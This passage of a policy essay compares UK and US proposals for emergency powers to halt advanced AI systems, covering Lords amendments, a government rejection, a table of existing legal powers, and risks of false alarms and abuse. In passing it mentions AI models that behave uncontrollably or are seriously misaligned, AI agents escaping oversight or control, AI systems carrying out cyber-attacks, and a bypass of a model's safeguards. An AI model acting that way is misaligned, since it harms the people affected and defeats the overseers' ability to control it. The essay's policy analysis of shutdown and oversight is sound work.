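Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued in the Lords on 1 September for a last-resort power. According to Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026), he warned that the security services and regulators had no flexible legal means of physically or digitally halting an advanced autonomous model that was behaving uncontrollably, suffering a worsening failure or seriously misaligned. A misaligned model pursues goals its makers did not intend. His description covers a model's behaviour as well as the damage it has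 already done, so it is wider than the trigger in Sobel's clause.

Sobel's amendment also covered data centres, and he presented the power as a last resort. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he was planning a separate AI Security Bill to "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", which would address the models in development that his new clause leaves out.

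The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson said that companies were responsible for making their products safe. Officials added that the government was considering whether it needed further targeted measures.

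That answers anyone who thinks a British switch could stop AI in general, but it does little to rebut the narrower proposal, which concerns a dangerous system running in a British data centre. The minister could shut that system down whatever happened in other countries. The government also did not explain which existing power it would use instead.

A month later the government moved closer to its critics' position. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports an announcement on 12 October that ministers would explore strengthening the Bill against AI risks. The government's National Cyber Security Centre, which deals with cyber-attacks, and its AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, were also working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents.

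The government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details to be set in later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Both readings are possible because the regulations have not been written.

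Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. It therefore addresses a different problem from a shutdown power. Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, objects that near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. He also says that when Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the minister what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with an example.

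Better information would still help officials trace an attack to its source. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) says that regulated organisations would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both reports. If two companies reported related incidents, the Centre could compare them without waiting for the companies to find each other.

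The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December. Neither Sobel's clause nor Clement-Jones's amendment is known to have been added to the Bill.

### The American bills and the wider survey

In the United States, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and in early September TechRadar described the bill as still in the very early stages. The FRONTIER Act also contains an emergency authority. Congress had not enacted any federal regime for stopping AI by 4 October, the date of the current version of Perez's article. State AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure, but do not give officials the power to halt a system. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

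Other countries have not gone much further. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements for stopping AI systems. None of the forty fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart.

His European example is the EU's AI Act, which requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". The rule governs how companies design their products. It would help a government that wanted to halt a system, because the means would exist, but it does not specify who may order the halt or on what evidence. A Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of what it calls intelligent information services.

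Perez argues for combining the two kinds of rule. Companies would have a duty to maintain a working way to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, and the authorities would have an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure level. Regulators and independent evaluators would also have a right to the evidence needed for that decision. Sobel's clause contains versions of the duty and the emergency power, but it requires the minister and operators to report only after a shutdown, which is too late to inform the decision to order one.

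### How the powers compare

The table covers the powers in force, Part 4 of the Bill, and Sobel's clause, but not the American bills or the Clement-Jones amendment. The standard of proof is what the person giving the order must believe or find.

| Power | Trigger | Standard of proof | Who orders | What can be stopped | Time limit | Review | Duty to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706 | Proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, also disaster or other emergency | President "deems it necessary" | President, or his science office once he has acted | Radio stations and wire facilities | Wire: six months after the threat ends. Radio: none | Courts, mainly on what the statute means | None |
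| Section 132 | Threat to public safety or health, or national security | Reasonable grounds | Minister, through Ofcom | Networks, services and associated facilities | None | Tribunal or High Court | None |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | National security | None published | Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to a model | None known | Probably very limited | None |
| Defense Production Act | Needs of national defence | President's own judgement | President or his delegate | Other uses of a company's facilities, indirectly | Until the power lapses | Courts, with deference | None |
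| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | President's own judgement | President or his delegate | Transactions with a foreign interest | One year, renewable | Courts; Congress by joint resolution | None |
| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Serious threat to welfare, environment or security | Maker "satisfied" that the conditions are met | King in Council or a senior minister | Almost anything, if proportionate | 30 days, renewable | Both Houses within seven days; courts | None for AI companies |
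| Part 4 of the Bill | Risk to national security | Minister's judgement of necessity and proportion | Minister | Activities of regulated organisations | Depends on the direction | Courts | General security duties |
| New clause 12 | Compromised systems and a catastrophic risk from AI | Reasonable grounds | Minister, once regulations allow it | Data centres and deployed AI systems | None | Report to Parliament; High Court | Equipment, secure channels and exercises |

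Only new clause 12 both names the AI system as something to switch off and requires the operator to practise doing it. The Civil Contingencies Act has the tightest control over how long an order can last and is the only one in the table that requires a parliamentary vote to keep an order going.

### False alarms and late alarms

A stopping power can fail because someone uses it wrongly or because nobody uses it in time. Perez illustrates the second failure with an accident at a railway station near Boston in February 2026. A man caught at the foot of an escalator lay there for more than twenty minutes while passengers walked past a marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Wrongly stopping an escalator can also injure people, since a sudden stop may throw riders.

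If Anthropic was right that the bypass was narrow, the June directive was a false alarm that left Anthropic's customers without a product for up to 19 days. The government has published too little for outsiders to judge. OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after the June alert was closer to the escalator case. A high legal threshold makes needless shutdowns rarer but makes it more likely that a dangerous system will be left running. Sobel's clause clearly increases that second risk, because it requires both a catastrophic risk and a system that is already compromised.

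Sceptics doubt that any switch would be quick enough because, Arab48 reports, some attacks by AI systems were discovered only after months, when the break-ins were largely over. This is a serious objection to relying on a switch alone, but a late shutdown can still be worth ordering because the system may begin another attack.

### Abuse and cost

Clement-Jones called his proposal a "democratically accountable" way to halt a runaway system. In Sobel's version, accountability comes mostly after the event. A minister could shut a whole data centre, including the websites of newspapers or political opponents hosted there, and Parliament would receive reasons within a week but would not have to vote. Adding a 30-day expiry and a vote, as in the Civil Contingencies Act, would deal with much of this. The June directive had even fewer safeguards, because officials published neither the order nor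 a finding that anyone could contest.

Compulsory shutdown equipment would also attract attackers. In the June debate, an MP said Norway and Denmark had discovered that someone could remotely disable hundreds of their Chinese-made buses. A channel that let a minister turn off British data centres would pose the same danger if a hostile state or an AI system gained control of it. This is a reason to send the minister's order to a person at the site who carries it out, although this would be somewhat slower.

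Sobel's clause gives operators no money towards the equipment or the exercises. Yet preparation could make a shutdown much less disruptive. An operator that had practised isolating one AI system could leave its other customers online, while an unprepared one might have to turn off the whole building. The difference is large in Britain because so many services share the same suppliers. Citing the competition regulator, Onwurah told the Commons that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. She also said that the government does not track how far its own departments depend on them.

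### Reliance on foreign providers

Miotti argues that Britain "is not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" when a threat arises on its own soil. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports the power but thinks it "only solves half the problem", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He says foreign technology companies and their governments already have, in effect, a kill switch over British infrastructure. He has an interest in saying so, since his company competes with them. ITPro also cites a survey by Proton, another competitor of the large American technology companies, in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services.

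The June directive is stronger evidence for the worry than either company's word. British users of Fable lost access because of an American order about foreigners, and no British minister had any say in it. Four days after the directive, Onwurah cited it in the Commons as an example of how a decision in Washington could disrupt British public services.

Britain's dependence on American data centres also limits what a British power could stop, because only the owner or the US government could shut down a dangerous model running in one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters that having switches was better than not having them, but that British politicians should concentrate on persuading the United States to slow AI development. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) covers the same objection to a switch in a single country.
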